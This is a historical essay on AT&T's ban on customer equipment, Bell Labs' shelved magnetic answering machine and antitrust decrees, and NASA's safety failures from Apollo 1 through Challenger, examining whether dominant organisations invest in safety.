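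Excessive signal power could disrupt other people's calls because a long-distance link carried many calls through the same amplifiers. Signals had to be strong enough to be heard over background noise, but if they were too strong, the amplifiers mixed them together, and everyone on the link might hear crackling or scraps of other conversations.

Engineers measure signal power in decibels, where a drop of 10 decibels cuts the power to a tenth. The best long-term average was 16 decibels below a milliwatt for each channel. Customers could send 3 decibels more, because the two people on a call seldom talk at once and some channels are always idle. They could add another decibel to make up for the usual loss beyond the local exchange. AT&T's limit at the exchange was therefore 12 decibels below a milliwatt, or about 0.06 milliwatts, averaged over three seconds.

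People who were only talking had no reason to exceed this limit. But someone sending computer data could reduce errors by sending a stronger signal, and this would worsen service for everyone else on the link.

The network also used a tone of 2,600 hertz, well within the range of the human voice, to help operate long-distance lines. A device that produced that tone by itself could disconnect a call or cause a billing error. AT&T's engineers also worried that faulty dialling could cause failures such as reaching a wrong number or charging a call to another household on a shared line (Temin, *Did regulation keep pace with technology?*).

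The fourth technical danger was cross talk, which occurs when one conversation leaks into another. The two wires in a pair have to be electrically balanced to keep cross talk low. A device that accidentally connected one wire to the ground could make it 20 decibels worse, a hundredfold increase in power. If two pairs in the same cable had this fault, the increase could reach 60 decibels, or a millionfold. The customer whose device caused the fault might notice nothing, which made such faults hard to trace.

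AT&T also argued that because it was responsible for keeping the whole system working, it needed absolute control over the quality, installation and maintenance of every part. It said that customers with outside equipment on the line would not know whom to blame when a call failed. It added that outside manufacturers would resist network improvements that made their own products obsolete.

### Hush-A-Phone

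The first important test of the rule involved the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that snapped onto the mouthpiece so that people nearby could not hear the conversation. It could not cause any of the electrical problems. Its maker had sold about 125,000 since 1921, but most fitted an obsolete type of telephone. By early 1950 about 40,000 were in use, compared with more than 35 million AT&T telephones.

In the late 1940s AT&T began warning customers and shops that the device broke its rules, and some distributors stopped selling it. Tran shows that in December 1948 the Hush-A-Phone Corporation complained to the FCC and asked it to declare the rule invalid, contrary to a popular version of the story in which AT&T sued the small company.

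At the hearings in 1950, AT&T argued that anyone in the country might receive a call from a Hush-A-Phone user. According to History of Computer Communications, the company said these people were "going to get a lousy telephone call" and counted this as harm. Acoustics experts Leo Beranek and J. C. R. Licklider testified for Hush-A-Phone. Their tests showed that the cup made voices sound boomy but still understandable.

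The FCC ruled for AT&T in December 1955, more than four years after it finished hearing arguments. It accepted that the cup did no physical damage to the network. AT&T had alleged only one physical effect, that the clumsy cup made a telephone more likely to be left off the hook, and the FCC dismissed this as largely conjectural. As evidence of harm, the FCC cited a loss of up to 13 decibels when the user pressed the cup tightly to the face for privacy. It found that this loss outweighed the benefit of privacy and called the device "deleterious to the telephone system".

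The FCC also relied on an earlier ruling that let customers use their own recording machines as long as the telephone company supplied and maintained the connection to the line. This precedent did not really support a ban, because it showed that AT&T could protect its network and still let customers use other companies' equipment.

The D.C. Circuit appeals court overturned the decision in November 1956 in *Hush-a-phone Corporation and Harry C. Tuttle v. United States of America*. Judge David Bazelon wrote that the cup affected only the two people on the call. AT&T did not object to customers cupping a hand around the mouthpiece and speaking quietly, though a hand might distort the voice more than the Hush-A-Phone, which had a filter to reduce the booming. The court held that customers had a right to use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental".

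Bazelon also criticised the procedure, under which AT&T could sell its own equipment until the FCC told it to stop, but a competitor had to wait for the FCC's permission. The FCC took four years to decide the case about the plastic cup, so delay alone could protect AT&T from competition.

In 1957 the FCC ordered AT&T to allow any device that did not injure its employees, damage its facilities or impair the service. AT&T changed its tariff as little as it could. It still banned all outside equipment that made an electrical connection to the network, and it left it to the makers of other devices to prove that their products were harmless. The FCC let the new tariff take effect.

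### Carterfone

Thomas Carter, a Texas businessman, began selling the Carterfone in 1959. It let someone on an ordinary telephone talk to someone on a mobile radio, such as a worker in an oil field. An operator placed a telephone handset in a cradle, and the device switched on the radio transmitter whenever the telephone caller spoke. The device was not wired to AT&T's line. Carter sold about 3,500 in seven years, while AT&T told customers that they could lose their service for using one. He brought an antitrust suit, and the courts referred the question of AT&T's tariff to the FCC.

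Temin reports that AT&T called the device useless and its manufacturer unstable, and said that customers would blame the telephone company when it failed. The FCC had accepted such arguments in the 1940s and 1950s. But Bernard Strassburg, who ran the agency's telephone bureau, was interested in connecting computers to the network and required AT&T to explain exactly how the network would be damaged.

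The FCC's hearing examiner found the Carterfone harmless but feared that a general right to connect outside devices could seriously damage the national network. The commissioners disagreed in *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968). They saw no need for one company to supply all the equipment, any more than one company had to make all the parts of a space probe. They said AT&T could set technical standards and revise them when it improved the network, and owners would have to rebuild or stop using outdated devices.

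The commissioners found that the tariff had been unlawful from the start. The examiner had excused AT&T's past conduct partly because the company had not known that the Carterfone was harmless. The commissioners replied that this was irrelevant, since AT&T had banned the device without regard to its effects. This was a serious criticism because AT&T defended the rule on safety grounds.

### A protective device for a fee

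AT&T began looking for an alternative before it lost the case. H. I. Romnes, an engineer who became its chairman in 1967, expected customers to connect many kinds of computer equipment and wanted a buffer between that equipment and the network. He appointed a committee to design new rules. Temin writes that its members, who were responsible for the network, exaggerated minor hazards and turned their fear of the unknown into detailed disaster scenarios.

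Experience gave some reason to worry less about outside equipment. The network had long carried calls from small independent companies with primitive equipment. Military bases connected their own equipment without protective devices, and television networks sent sound over AT&T's lines without evident trouble. These users had their own technicians, however, so their experience is weaker evidence that a cheap device wired up at home would be safe.

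Under tariffs that took effect on 1 January 1969, customers could connect their own equipment to the network, but only through a protective device that AT&T supplied, installed and maintained. The device kept dangerous voltages off the line and limited signal strength. AT&T also insisted on supplying the part that sent dialling signals, so a customer still could not plug another company's telephone directly into the network.

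The device was a reasonable safety measure. It would block harmful signals whatever the customer connected, and AT&T would not have to inspect its competitors' designs. Romnes told company executives that he welcomed competition and said "The more the merrier" about outside equipment.

But AT&T charged for the device. The committee thought it unfair to make ordinary customers pay for other people's experiments with computers. AT&T did not require the device on its own telephones, so the fee made competitors' equipment more expensive to use. Temin, who is sympathetic to AT&T on some other matters, thinks the company handled the pricing badly and did not consider how it would look in an antitrust case. The FCC allowed the tariffs without a formal investigation, although Nicholas Johnson, the commissioner who had written the Carterfone decision, dissented.

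### What the engineers concluded in 1970

The FCC asked the National Academy of Sciences to examine the technical arguments. The academy's fifteen-member panel included one person from AT&T and one from its research arm, Bell Laboratories, as well as people from computer makers, a railway and research institutes. The academy published the panel's conclusions in *A Technical Analysis of the Common Carrier/User Interconnections Area* (1970).

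The panel agreed with AT&T that uncontrolled connection would damage the network as it then existed, and found that AT&T's limits on signals had a sound technical basis. The network had no filters or limiters to correct a signal that was too strong. The panel was less worried about stray voltages damaging equipment, because they could damage only the equipment at the end of one customer's line. It thought the danger to workers was perhaps the easiest to prevent, since the voltage could enter only where the customer's device joined the line.

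AT&T did less well on the question of who should supply the equipment. The panel concluded that engineers could describe the dangers and limits clearly enough for anyone with normal technical competence to follow them. It found two adequate remedies, which the FCC could use separately or together:

- AT&T's protective devices.
- A programme of technical standards and certification, with enforcement that covered installation and maintenance as well as the equipment itself.

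The panel saw no technical reason why either remedy would greatly restrict innovation, and it thought certification would give users more opportunities to innovate. It left the choice to the FCC because the economic consequences were outside its remit. It also reported that telephone companies, users and manufacturers often misunderstood one another because they shared information poorly. A manufacturer would struggle to design a safe device without knowing the limits it had to meet.

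### Published limits instead of a ban

The FCC opened a formal inquiry in 1972 and decided to certify equipment in orders of 1975 and 1976. Manufacturers would register each model with the FCC, which would check that it met the technical limits. Customers could then connect registered equipment without a protective device. They could still use unregistered equipment with AT&T's protective device. The Fourth Circuit's *North Carolina Utilities Commission v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977) explains that the telephone companies' own equipment had to meet the same requirements.

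Telephone companies and state regulators challenged the FCC's programme in court and lost. They were concerned partly that companies that lost equipment rentals might have to raise the price of local service. In 1976, after the FCC had adopted the first part of the programme, AT&T's lobbyists also promoted a bill in Congress that would have reversed both the Carterfone and Hush-A-Phone decisions, but it failed.

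The new rules became Part 68 of the FCC's regulations. They covered four kinds of harm: electrical hazards to telephone workers, damage to telephone company equipment, billing errors, and worse service for people who were not on the call. The last category followed the distinction Bazelon had drawn in 1956, so the rules did not cover poor sound that affected only the people on the call.

The FCC's strict *Hazardous voltage limitations* allowed no conceivable failure of the equipment to put more than 70 volts on the telephone connection for longer than a second, apart from the voltages used for signalling. According to the FCC's *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review of Part 68* (2000), the first rules drew largely on the telephone companies' internal standards, because few people elsewhere knew how telephones and the network affected each other.

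The network kept working, and customers could buy cheap telephones from many manufacturers. The market for answering machines and computer modems grew. At public meetings in 1999, telephone companies and equipment makers agreed that the network still needed protection and that all or nearly all of the technical requirements were necessary. The FCC then proposed to leave most of the standards and testing to industry, and suggested that manufacturers might certify their own products. The FCC was judging its own programme, but it is unlikely to have proposed this if registered equipment had been electrocuting workers or disrupting service.

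A drawback of the programme was that the FCC had to go through a long legal process to change a technical rule. It granted exemptions so that new technology, including early broadband equipment, did not have to wait.

### How much of the claim held up

AT&T was right that a shared network needs limits. A customer could benefit from sending a signal that harmed other callers, and a fault in one house could injure a worker who had no way of knowing about it. Competition would not have solved either problem, because the people at risk were not the ones buying the equipment. A complete ban was also easy to enforce, since a repairman could recognise another company's device without testing it.

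AT&T's argument about divided responsibility was partly right. After the ban ended, someone had to work out whether a fault was in the customer's equipment or on the line. This problem justified clear standards and perhaps a repair charge, but not a ban on devices that worked properly.

AT&T was wrong that safety required a single supplier. Part 68 protected the network from the same dangers while allowing many suppliers, often by applying the telephone companies' own technical limits. The ban also left the network open to the hobbyists and fraudsters called phone phreaks, who made free long-distance calls by playing a 2,600-hertz tone into ordinary telephones, including AT&T's own. The lasting remedy was to redesign the network so that control signals travelled separately from voices.

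AT&T's motives were probably mixed. Its engineers seem to have believed in the dangers, and the panel confirmed their limits were sound. But the company applied the same rule to a plastic cup as to a machine that could put household current on the line, and it kept most of the ban after a court told the FCC to distinguish between harmless and harmful devices. AT&T had used a protective connection for customers' recording machines since before the Hush-A-Phone decision, but it did not seriously look for a less restrictive general rule until 1967, when the Carterfone case was already under way.

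AT&T's technical standards are evidence that a monopolist can do careful safety engineering without a rival or a disaster to prompt it. The company had to keep its own network working, and it had the time and money to calculate what the network could tolerate. It had much less reason to help other manufacturers meet those limits, and almost thirty years passed between the Hush-A-Phone complaint and the registration programme that required AT&T to accept their equipment.

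## What Bell Labs developed, shelved and was made to share

AT&T spent part of its income on Bell Telephone Laboratories, which for decades was probably the most inventive industrial laboratory in the world. Its engineers built equipment that ran for decades with very few failures. AT&T's managers kept at least one of the laboratory's inventions from customers because they feared it would reduce telephone use. In 1956 the government made AT&T license its patents to other companies for free, and new firms outside the telephone industry gained the most.

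### Telephone bills and basic research

AT&T set up Bell Labs in 1925. The local telephone companies it owned paid for research and systems engineering, and Western Electric paid to develop the equipment it manufactured. Customers covered much of this cost through their telephone bills. Tim Wu, in *How Ma Bell Shelved the Future for 60 Years*, an excerpt from a 2010 book, compares the arrangement to a tax that Americans paid for basic science.

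By 1950 Bell Labs had 6,000 employees. About a third were scientists and engineers, or 1 per cent of all those in the United States, according to *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017). The staff had grown to 25,000 shortly before AT&T's breakup in 1984 (American Heritage, *Bell Labs*).

When Bell Labs opened, nobody knew which branch of science would help with electrical communication. AT&T was so large that it could expect to use almost any discovery somewhere in its business, and no rival would copy it first. Schumpeter saw this advantage in large firms with secure markets.

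The best-known result was the transistor, which three Bell Labs physicists invented in 1947. Like a vacuum tube, it can amplify a current or switch it on and off, but it is smaller, uses less power and has no filament to burn out. In 1948 Claude Shannon founded information theory, which gives, among other things, the highest rate at which a noisy line can carry messages with almost no errors.

Walter Shewhart had developed statistical quality control by the early 1930s. An inspector measures a few items from each batch and plots their average on a chart. Some variation is normal, but an average outside limits calculated from earlier batches suggests that something in the factory has changed, so engineers can look for the cause before many defective parts are shipped.

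More than half of AT&T's patents were outside telecommunications, partly because of this broad research and partly because of its military work in the Second World War.

### Equipment that had to last

The first transatlantic telephone cable, opened in 1956, needed amplifiers at regular intervals along the seabed. Replacing one meant sending a ship to haul up the cable, so Bell Labs designed them to work for at least twenty years without maintenance. Its engineers used a type of vacuum tube they had already tested for years instead of the newly invented transistor. The cable stayed in service for twenty-two years.

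Telephone exchanges had equally strict targets. The No. 1 ESS, AT&T's first large electronic exchange, entered service in 1965. Its designers allowed it no more than two hours of downtime in forty years, an average of three minutes a year. They gave it two central processors that did the same work at the same time and compared results. If the results differed, the exchange ran tests to find which processor was at fault and kept running on the other while a technician repaired the faulty one.

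This work resembles safety engineering, because a failed telephone exchange can stop someone from calling an ambulance. AT&T did it although no competitor or disaster forced it to, and for the cable it chose a proven component over a more advanced one.

But AT&T also had strong financial reasons to make its equipment reliable. It owned the exchanges, the cables and nearly all the telephones, so it paid for most repairs. Rate-of-return regulation also made expensive, durable equipment more attractive, as Spence's analysis would predict. Its record on reliability is therefore weak evidence of how it would have treated a danger that cost it nothing.

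### Clarence Hickman's answering machine

In 1934, callers to Bell Labs could hear a recorded greeting and leave a message. The answering machine was about six feet tall and stood in the office of Clarence Hickman, an engineer working on magnetic recording. The trial lasted six months. AT&T did not offer customers an answering machine for another seventeen years, according to Smithsonian magazine's *How the Spread of the Answering Machine Got Put on Hold*.

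The Danish engineer Valdemar Poulsen had already built a recorder in the 1890s that stored sound as a magnetic pattern along a steel wire. The wire had to run at six to ten feet a second to capture high notes, because the magnetic field spread along it and blurred one part of the signal into the next. The wire also twisted as it moved, which made it hard to put the magnets close together.

Hickman replaced the wire with a thin steel tape that could not twist and put magnets directly opposite each other on either side of it. The field then passed straight through the tape and spread much less, so the tape could move more slowly. In *Sound Recording on Magnetic Tape*, he reported good results at 16 inches a second and said that half that speed was often enough for speech. He wrote that the idea "did not require much brain" in a letter that Brady published in *Clarence Hickman #2* (1999).

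The historian Mark Clark found Hickman's notebook and the company's memoranda in AT&T's archives and published a study of the case in 1993. *Better, Faster, Cheaper* (Saunders and Levine, 2004) summarises his findings. Bell Labs began funding the research in 1930, and outside firms, including the Dictaphone Corporation, urged it to produce recorders. But managers stopped commercial development because they thought people would use the telephone less if someone might be recording them.

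According to the memoranda, for example, businesspeople might not negotiate by telephone if the other side could record what they said, and people with something illegal or immoral to discuss would avoid the telephone altogether. Wiretapping was legal at the time, so customers already worried about privacy. An AT&T executive wrote in 1930 that recorders would "greatly restrict the use of the telephone".

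AT&T had other reasons too. It did not want customers attaching devices it did not control, and it feared that expanding into entertainment would attract more antitrust attention. But its concern about lost calls is a clear case of the replacement effect, since it expected the new product to reduce its existing profit.

From 1936, AT&T let customers forward calls to an answering service, where an operator wrote down messages (Recording History's *AT&T's Response*). The service was reliable but expensive. It kept customers using the telephone network and created no recordings.

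### How good the shelved invention was

AT&T's decision would matter less if the recorder had been too crude to sell. Early magnetic recorders were clumsy. Engel and Hammar's *A Selected History of Magnetic Recording* describes one that the British company Marconi built for the BBC in 1935. It recorded for half an hour on a reel of steel tape that was two feet across and weighed 9 kilograms. A badly threaded reel could fly apart like a watch spring.

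Hickman's recorder was more practical. It fit half an hour of sound on a coil nine inches across and recorded frequencies up to 8,000 hertz. The 1936 version of the German Magnetophon, which used plastic tape coated with iron particles, reached only 5,000 hertz and had similar background noise. Both were worse than the best gramophone records, but a telephone line of the 1930s carried little above 3,000 hertz, so Hickman's machine was good enough for messages.

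Price is a better objection, but it applies mainly to households. A Magnetophon cost more than five months of a German technician's pay, and few households would have bought Hickman's six-foot prototype. Businesses could have afforded one, and some had asked AT&T for permission to use other recorders. Recording History's *Telephone Recording Finally Finds a Market* cites a wax-cylinder telephone recorder that the Columbia company announced in 1926. AT&T tested such devices and refused to let ordinary customers connect them to the public network.

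AT&T also could not stop others from developing magnetic recording. The Magnetophon went on show in Berlin in 1935, and German engineers greatly improved its sound in 1940. During the Second World War, the US government paid two other American organisations to develop magnetic recorders for the armed forces. MIT Technology Review's *Making Steel Speak* says magnetic recording took so long to catch on mainly because recorders used solid steel, and less for business reasons.

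Wu exaggerates when he says that AT&T concealed Hickman's research for more than sixty years. *Sound Recording on Magnetic Tape* (1937) appeared in AT&T's own technical journal, with diagrams and measurements that other engineers could use. The story of the answering machine and the reasons for dropping it probably did stay hidden. AT&T did more harm by banning other companies' recorders from its network, because the ban kept Americans from buying machines that AT&T had chosen not to make.

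AT&T left other inventions unused besides the recorder. In the 1930s the FCC found that the company owned or controlled 9,255 patents and used only 4,225. Some of the rest were probably useless, and others came from research in fields where AT&T did no business.

Saunders and Levine also accuse AT&T of suppressing wireless telephony for more than four decades. Under a 1926 agreement, AT&T withdrew from radio broadcasting and received exclusive rights to other companies' patents on two-way wireless calls. Saunders and Levine admit they are guessing at the company's motives, and they did not assess how good the technology was. AT&T began a mobile telephone service in St Louis in 1946 but could not expand such services without radio frequencies from the FCC. The evidence of suppression is much weaker here than in Hickman's case.

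### Ninety years to replace the operators

AT&T was also slow to adopt automatic switching, which lets callers dial a number instead of asking an operator to connect them. An undertaker named Almon Strowger invented it in 1889. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919, and converted its last exchange to dial, on an island off California, in 1978.

*Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) attributes AT&T's delay in replacing telephone operators to how much of its business depended on them, rather than to a monopolist's neglect of a better technology. Besides connecting calls, operators timed them, wrote the billing tickets, helped people who did not know a number and reported faults. AT&T had designed its telephones, directories and prices around operators. To replace them, it had to rewire exchanges or put up new buildings,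 find other ways to do the billing, and teach the public to dial. It also had to put letters on the dial, because telephone numbers began with the name of an exchange.

Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to show why it might not pay to automate only the switching. Suppose connecting and billing a call costs 85 cents when people do both. If a machine connects the call and a person still does the billing, the machine saves some labour, but the two methods fit together badly and the cost rises to 90 cents. If machines do both, the cost falls to 65 cents, but the company has to pay for two machines at once, which is worthwhile only if it handles enough calls.

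Much of the later delay was due to the difference in call numbers between large cities and small towns. With 45,000 subscribers there are more than a billion possible pairs of callers, so large cities needed ever more operators and complicated switchboards. In a small town a few operators could manage, and a machine saved little. AT&T began recommending automatic switching for large cities in 1917 and had converted 60 per cent of its system by 1940, but the rest took nearly forty more years.

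Feigenbaum and Gross searched more than 26,000 newspaper pages for the dates when cities switched to dialling, then compared census records from cities that had and had not switched. In places with up to 100,000 people, the number of operators fell by almost half after the switch. The telephone companies hired more clerks, mechanics and electrical engineers, which fits the argument that AT&T had to reorganise much of its work.

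The timing also suggests that monopoly alone doesn't explain AT&T's slow adoption of automatic switching. AT&T tried automatic equipment in the early 1900s, when it was competing with thousands of independent companies, and found that it brought no real savings. It adopted the technology after the 1913 settlement made it a regulated monopoly. Regulation may have encouraged the change, because AT&T could earn a return on switching machines but not on operators' wages.

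Some independent companies installed Strowger's system before AT&T did, especially in rural areas where they struggled to staff an exchange at night. They had less to reorganise, but they may also have been keener to attract customers. There was no second national telephone company to compare with AT&T, so it remains possible that a rival would have made it move faster. On the available evidence, the cost of reorganising explains more of the delay than monopoly does.

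### The 1956 decree

In January 1949 the government sued to separate AT&T from Western Electric and to split Western Electric into three competing companies. It accused AT&T of shutting out other manufacturers, partly by refusing to license patents.

In the same year, AT&T took over management of Sandia, the nuclear weapons laboratory, at President Truman's request. The Defense Department, which relied on Bell Labs for many other projects, helped AT&T get the lawsuit suspended in 1952 because of the Korean War. The Secretary of Defense later wrote that separating Western Electric would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation". The Attorney General invited AT&T to propose concessions that would do the company no real harm.

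The two sides settled in January 1956 with a consent decree, a court order that both accept without a trial. AT&T kept Western Electric but had to license all its existing patents without charge, except to three large companies that already had exchange agreements with it, and to license future patents at reasonable rates. It also had to stay out of every business except telecommunications. The decree covered 7,820 patents, 1.3 per cent of those in force in the United States.

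Watzinger and colleagues studied what other inventors did with AT&T's patents. A new patent has to cite the earlier patents it builds on, even if they are free to use, so a patent's citations give a rough count of the later inventions that built on it. The researchers compared 4,533 AT&T patents from before the lawsuit with about 70,000 patents belonging to others. Each comparison patent came from the same year and technical field as an AT&T patent and had received the same number of citations before 1949.

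The two groups received almost equal numbers of citations from 1949 to 1954. AT&T's patents then pulled ahead in 1955, after the company had offered to license them, and the gap closed around 1960, when many of them expired. Over five years, other companies cited AT&T's patents 17 per cent more than they otherwise would have. The increase was 32 per cent among start-ups and individual inventors but only about 6 per cent among large, older companies.

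All of the gain came from outside the telephone equipment industry. Free patents were of little use to a telephone manufacturer, since AT&T's local companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect anyone else's telephones. The journal version by Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) again found a lasting increase only in other industries. Citations are an imperfect measure, partly because patent examiners add some of them, but their imperfection would not easily explain why the gap opened when it did.

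The decree and the lawsuit before it also helped other companies turn the transistor, which AT&T had funded with telephone revenue, into new products. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, said the suit had allowed independent chip makers "to really get started". The decree also shifted AT&T's own research towards telecommunications, because the company could no longer enter other businesses.

### The breakup in 1984

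The government sued again in 1974, after competitors complained that AT&T would not connect their equipment or long-distance services to its local networks. Under a 1982 settlement, AT&T gave up its local telephone companies on 1 January 1984. These became seven regional companies that could buy equipment from anyone. Western Electric's share of their purchases fell from 92 per cent in 1982 to 58 per cent in 1986.

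After the breakup, which many people had feared would ruin Bell Labs, American inventors filed 19 per cent more patents a year in the fields where AT&T had been active, or about 1,065 more. Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022) estimated this in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* by comparing patents in those fields with patents in similar fields where AT&T had not been active. The true increase could plausibly be from 7 to 31 per cent. The new patents also covered a wider range of technical approaches.

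After the breakup, AT&T and its former subsidiaries filed about 24 per cent fewer patents than Watzinger and Schnitzer estimate they would have without it, but just as many important ones. Other companies more than made up for the loss. These results run only to 1990, which may be too soon to judge the effect on basic research, since the value of a discovery can take decades to become clear. Patent counts also don't measure whether telephone service became more or less reliable.

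### Where AT&T spent its freedom

AT&T was most willing to fund work that made its own network cheaper to run, larger or more durable. It could also afford research with no obvious use, because customers helped pay for it and no competitor could undercut its prices. It was least willing to develop products that might reduce telephone calls, or to let outsiders sell equipment to its customers. Bell Labs often had the necessary knowledge in both cases, but AT&T managers protecting the monopoly decided what reached the public.

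AT&T's reliability engineering, like its technical standards for the network, gives some reason to hope that a secure leader will spend on safety. But regulated prices could cover both reliability and expansion, so AT&T did not have to give up one for the other. An uncontested leader that has to slow its own growth to protect other people faces a harder choice than AT&T did.

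## NASA's safety record and safety staff after the race to the Moon

NASA never had a secure income like AT&T's, because it depended on Congress for money every year. Its best argument for that money was the race with the Soviet Union, which the United States won when Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in July 1969. NASA later lost two Space Shuttles and their crews, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. Inquiries into both accidents found serious weaknesses in how NASA handled safety. But NASA had also lost a crew during the race, so it is not obvious that winning made spaceflight more dangerous.

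### The Apollo 1 fire

In 1961, when American astronauts had spent only 15 minutes in space, President Kennedy set NASA the goal of landing on the Moon before the end of the decade. On 27 January 1967 Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a launch inside the first crewed Apollo capsule. The cabin was filled with pure oxygen at slightly above atmospheric pressure, which makes many ordinary materials burn fiercely. A fire broke out, probably in faulty wiring, and spread through nylon netting and Velcro. The hatch opened inwards, so the pressure of the hot gas held it shut, and all three men died. NASA had not classed the test as hazardous because the rocket was unfuelled.

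The deadline probably contributed to the Apollo 1 fire. When the manufacturer delivered the capsule in August 1966, 113 significant engineering changes were unfinished, and engineers ordered another 623 afterwards. Gene Kranz, a flight director, later recalled telling his staff that they had cared too much about the schedule and ignored the problems they saw every day. Past success also made people careless, because NASA had used pure oxygen on all its earlier crewed flights without a fire.

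NASA then flew no crews for almost 21 months. It designed a hatch that opened outward in seconds, replaced much of the flammable material, and used a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen in the cabin on the launch pad. Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, a group of outside experts that still reviews NASA's work. The race did not prevent any of this. However, the Soviet Union did not get far ahead during the pause, because its own crewed flights stopped for a year and a half after a parachute failure killed the cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov in April 1967.

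NASA soon took large risks again. In December 1968 it sent Apollo 8 around the Moon on the first crewed flight of the Saturn V rocket, although two engines had shut down early on the rocket's previous flight. It did so partly because the lunar lander was late and partly because intelligence suggested that the Soviet Union might send a crew around the Moon first.

### A smaller budget and a cheaper spacecraft

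NASA's budget had begun to fall before anyone reached the Moon. The figures below, from the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), are adjusted for inflation.

| Fiscal year | NASA budget (billions of 2002 dollars) |
|---|---|
| 1965 | 24.7 |
| 1975 | 10.1 |
| 1985 | 11.6 |
| 1993 | 17.1 |
| 2002 | 14.9 |

NASA's funding fell by 59 per cent between 1965 and 1975, which shows how much of it had depended on the goal of reaching the Moon. At its peak NASA received almost 4 per cent of federal spending, but from the early 1970s it got about 1 per cent or less. In 1970 it cancelled three planned Moon landings.

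NASA wanted a space station, a reusable spacecraft to supply it and eventually a mission to Mars. In January 1972, President Nixon approved only the spacecraft, the Space Shuttle. To justify its cost without a station to supply, NASA promised frequent flights at roughly $10 million each. One early plan called for a launch every week, which would have required the Shuttle to carry nearly all American satellites.

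Tight limits on development spending also made NASA give up a fully reusable design for a cheaper one with solid-fuel boosters and a disposable fuel tank. A failed seal in one of the boosters destroyed Challenger, and foam from the tank destroyed Columbia. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called the design "inherently vulnerable" and traced it to compromises made when the government approved the Shuttle. This design choice is the most direct link between the end of the race and the accidents, although a more expensive design might have had its own dangers.

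The Shuttle never came close to the promised flight rate. NASA declared it operational in 1982, as if it were an airliner, and flew it nine times in 1985, its busiest year before the first accident. At the time, NASA was planning to reach 24 flights a year by 1990.

### Challenger

Workers assembled each booster from sections and sealed the joints with pairs of rubber O-rings. When the booster ignited, the pressure inside bent the joints slightly open, and the rings had to spring into the widening gap within a fraction of a second to keep the hot gas in. Cold rubber springs back more slowly. Engineers found a partly burned ring after the second Shuttle flight, in 1981. After the coldest launch up to that time, at 12°C in January 1985, they found that hot gas had blown past the first ring in two joints.

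On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, advised NASA by telephone not to launch Challenger below 12°C. Freezing weather was forecast for the launch the next morning. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center objected that the evidence about temperature was inconclusive, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Their objection had some basis, since gas had also leaked past a booster seal on a warm day. Thiokol's managers left the call to talk among themselves, and one of them told the head of engineering to put on his management hat. They then withdrew the advice over their engineers' objections. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, killing all seven people on board.

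President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers, a former Secretary of State. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's summary of its findings, NASA had made the contractor prove that launching was unsafe, when NASA should have demanded proof that it was safe. The commission described NASA's safety system as "silent". Safety staff had not analysed the trend in damage to the rings, the rules for reporting problems were inadequate, and some records misrepresented how critical the joint was. Nobody had invited a safety specialist to the telephone call. The Rogers Commission's own report adds that staff reductions at Marshall and at NASA headquarters had seriously limited safety and quality work, and that some safety offices answered to the managers whose work they were supposed to check.

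Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, wrote in an appendix to its report that people at NASA put the chance of a fatal failure anywhere from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher estimates came from working engineers and the lowest from management. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. For the main engines, engineers at Marshall estimated the risk of failure at 1 in 300, while NASA's management estimated it at 1 in 100,000.

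The Shuttle eventually flew 135 times and failed catastrophically twice, or about once in 68 flights. The engineers' estimates of the risk were roughly right, while the managers' were too low by a factor of more than a thousand. The people at NASA who knew of the danger could not stop a launch.

NASA was under pressure to launch even without a race to the Moon. The higher flight rate had compressed training and left crews short of spare parts. Europe's Ariane rocket provided some competition for satellite launches, but much of the pressure came from NASA's own promises to Congress and its customers that flights would be routine. Each delay made that claim harder to defend.

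### How a known fault became acceptable

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA's engineers and managers had gradually come to accept damage to the shuttle's O-rings, mostly while following the rules. She called this the "normalization of deviance". Her account challenged the idea that managers had knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to the schedule.

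Engineers came to accept damage to the rings in small steps. The design allowed no burning of the rings, so the first damage departed from it. Engineers investigated, found an explanation and calculated that the ring could lose more material and still seal the joint. A second ring also seemed to provide a backup. The Shuttle flew again and came back safely, which appeared to confirm the analysis, and engineers came to expect damage. When worse damage appeared, they compared it with the previous flight's damage instead of the original requirement that there should be none.

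Feynman criticized NASA for claiming that an O-ring had a safety factor of three because it had burned only a third of the way through. A bridge with a safety factor of three can carry three times the expected load without any damage. If a beam cracks a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, because the designer did not expect the beam to crack.

Vaughan thought the need to keep flying influenced which explanations seemed reasonable, so people at NASA did not feel they were taking a forbidden risk. In her account, the causes were more complicated than a choice between safety and money. Risks can become normalized during a race too, and NASA's use of pure oxygen before 1967 looks like an earlier example. But Vaughan also argued that NASA's engineering culture changed after Apollo, as the agency relied more on contractors and paperwork and had to please the politicians who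 controlled its budget.

Success on the Moon may have made this worse. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board adopted the organisational researcher Garry Brewer's description of NASA as an organisation that thought it was perfect. Its staff were proud of Apollo and believed that nobody else knew how to fly people safely, so they were reluctant to accept outside criticism.

### Reforms and their reversal

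NASA took 32 months to redesign the boosters and fly again. It moved control of the Shuttle to headquarters in Washington, as the commission had recommended, and set up a safety office there. But each space centre kept its own safety organisation, which answered to the centre's director, so the new office lacked the direct authority the commission had wanted.

In early 1991, less than three years after the Shuttle returned to flight, NASA announced that it would cut the programme's costs by 3 to 5 per cent a year. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board linked this decision to a view that NASA had overreacted to the Challenger accident and that its many layers of inspection had become bloated. In 1989 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, had warned that if the Shuttle were 98 per cent reliable, there would be an even chance of losing one within 34 flights.

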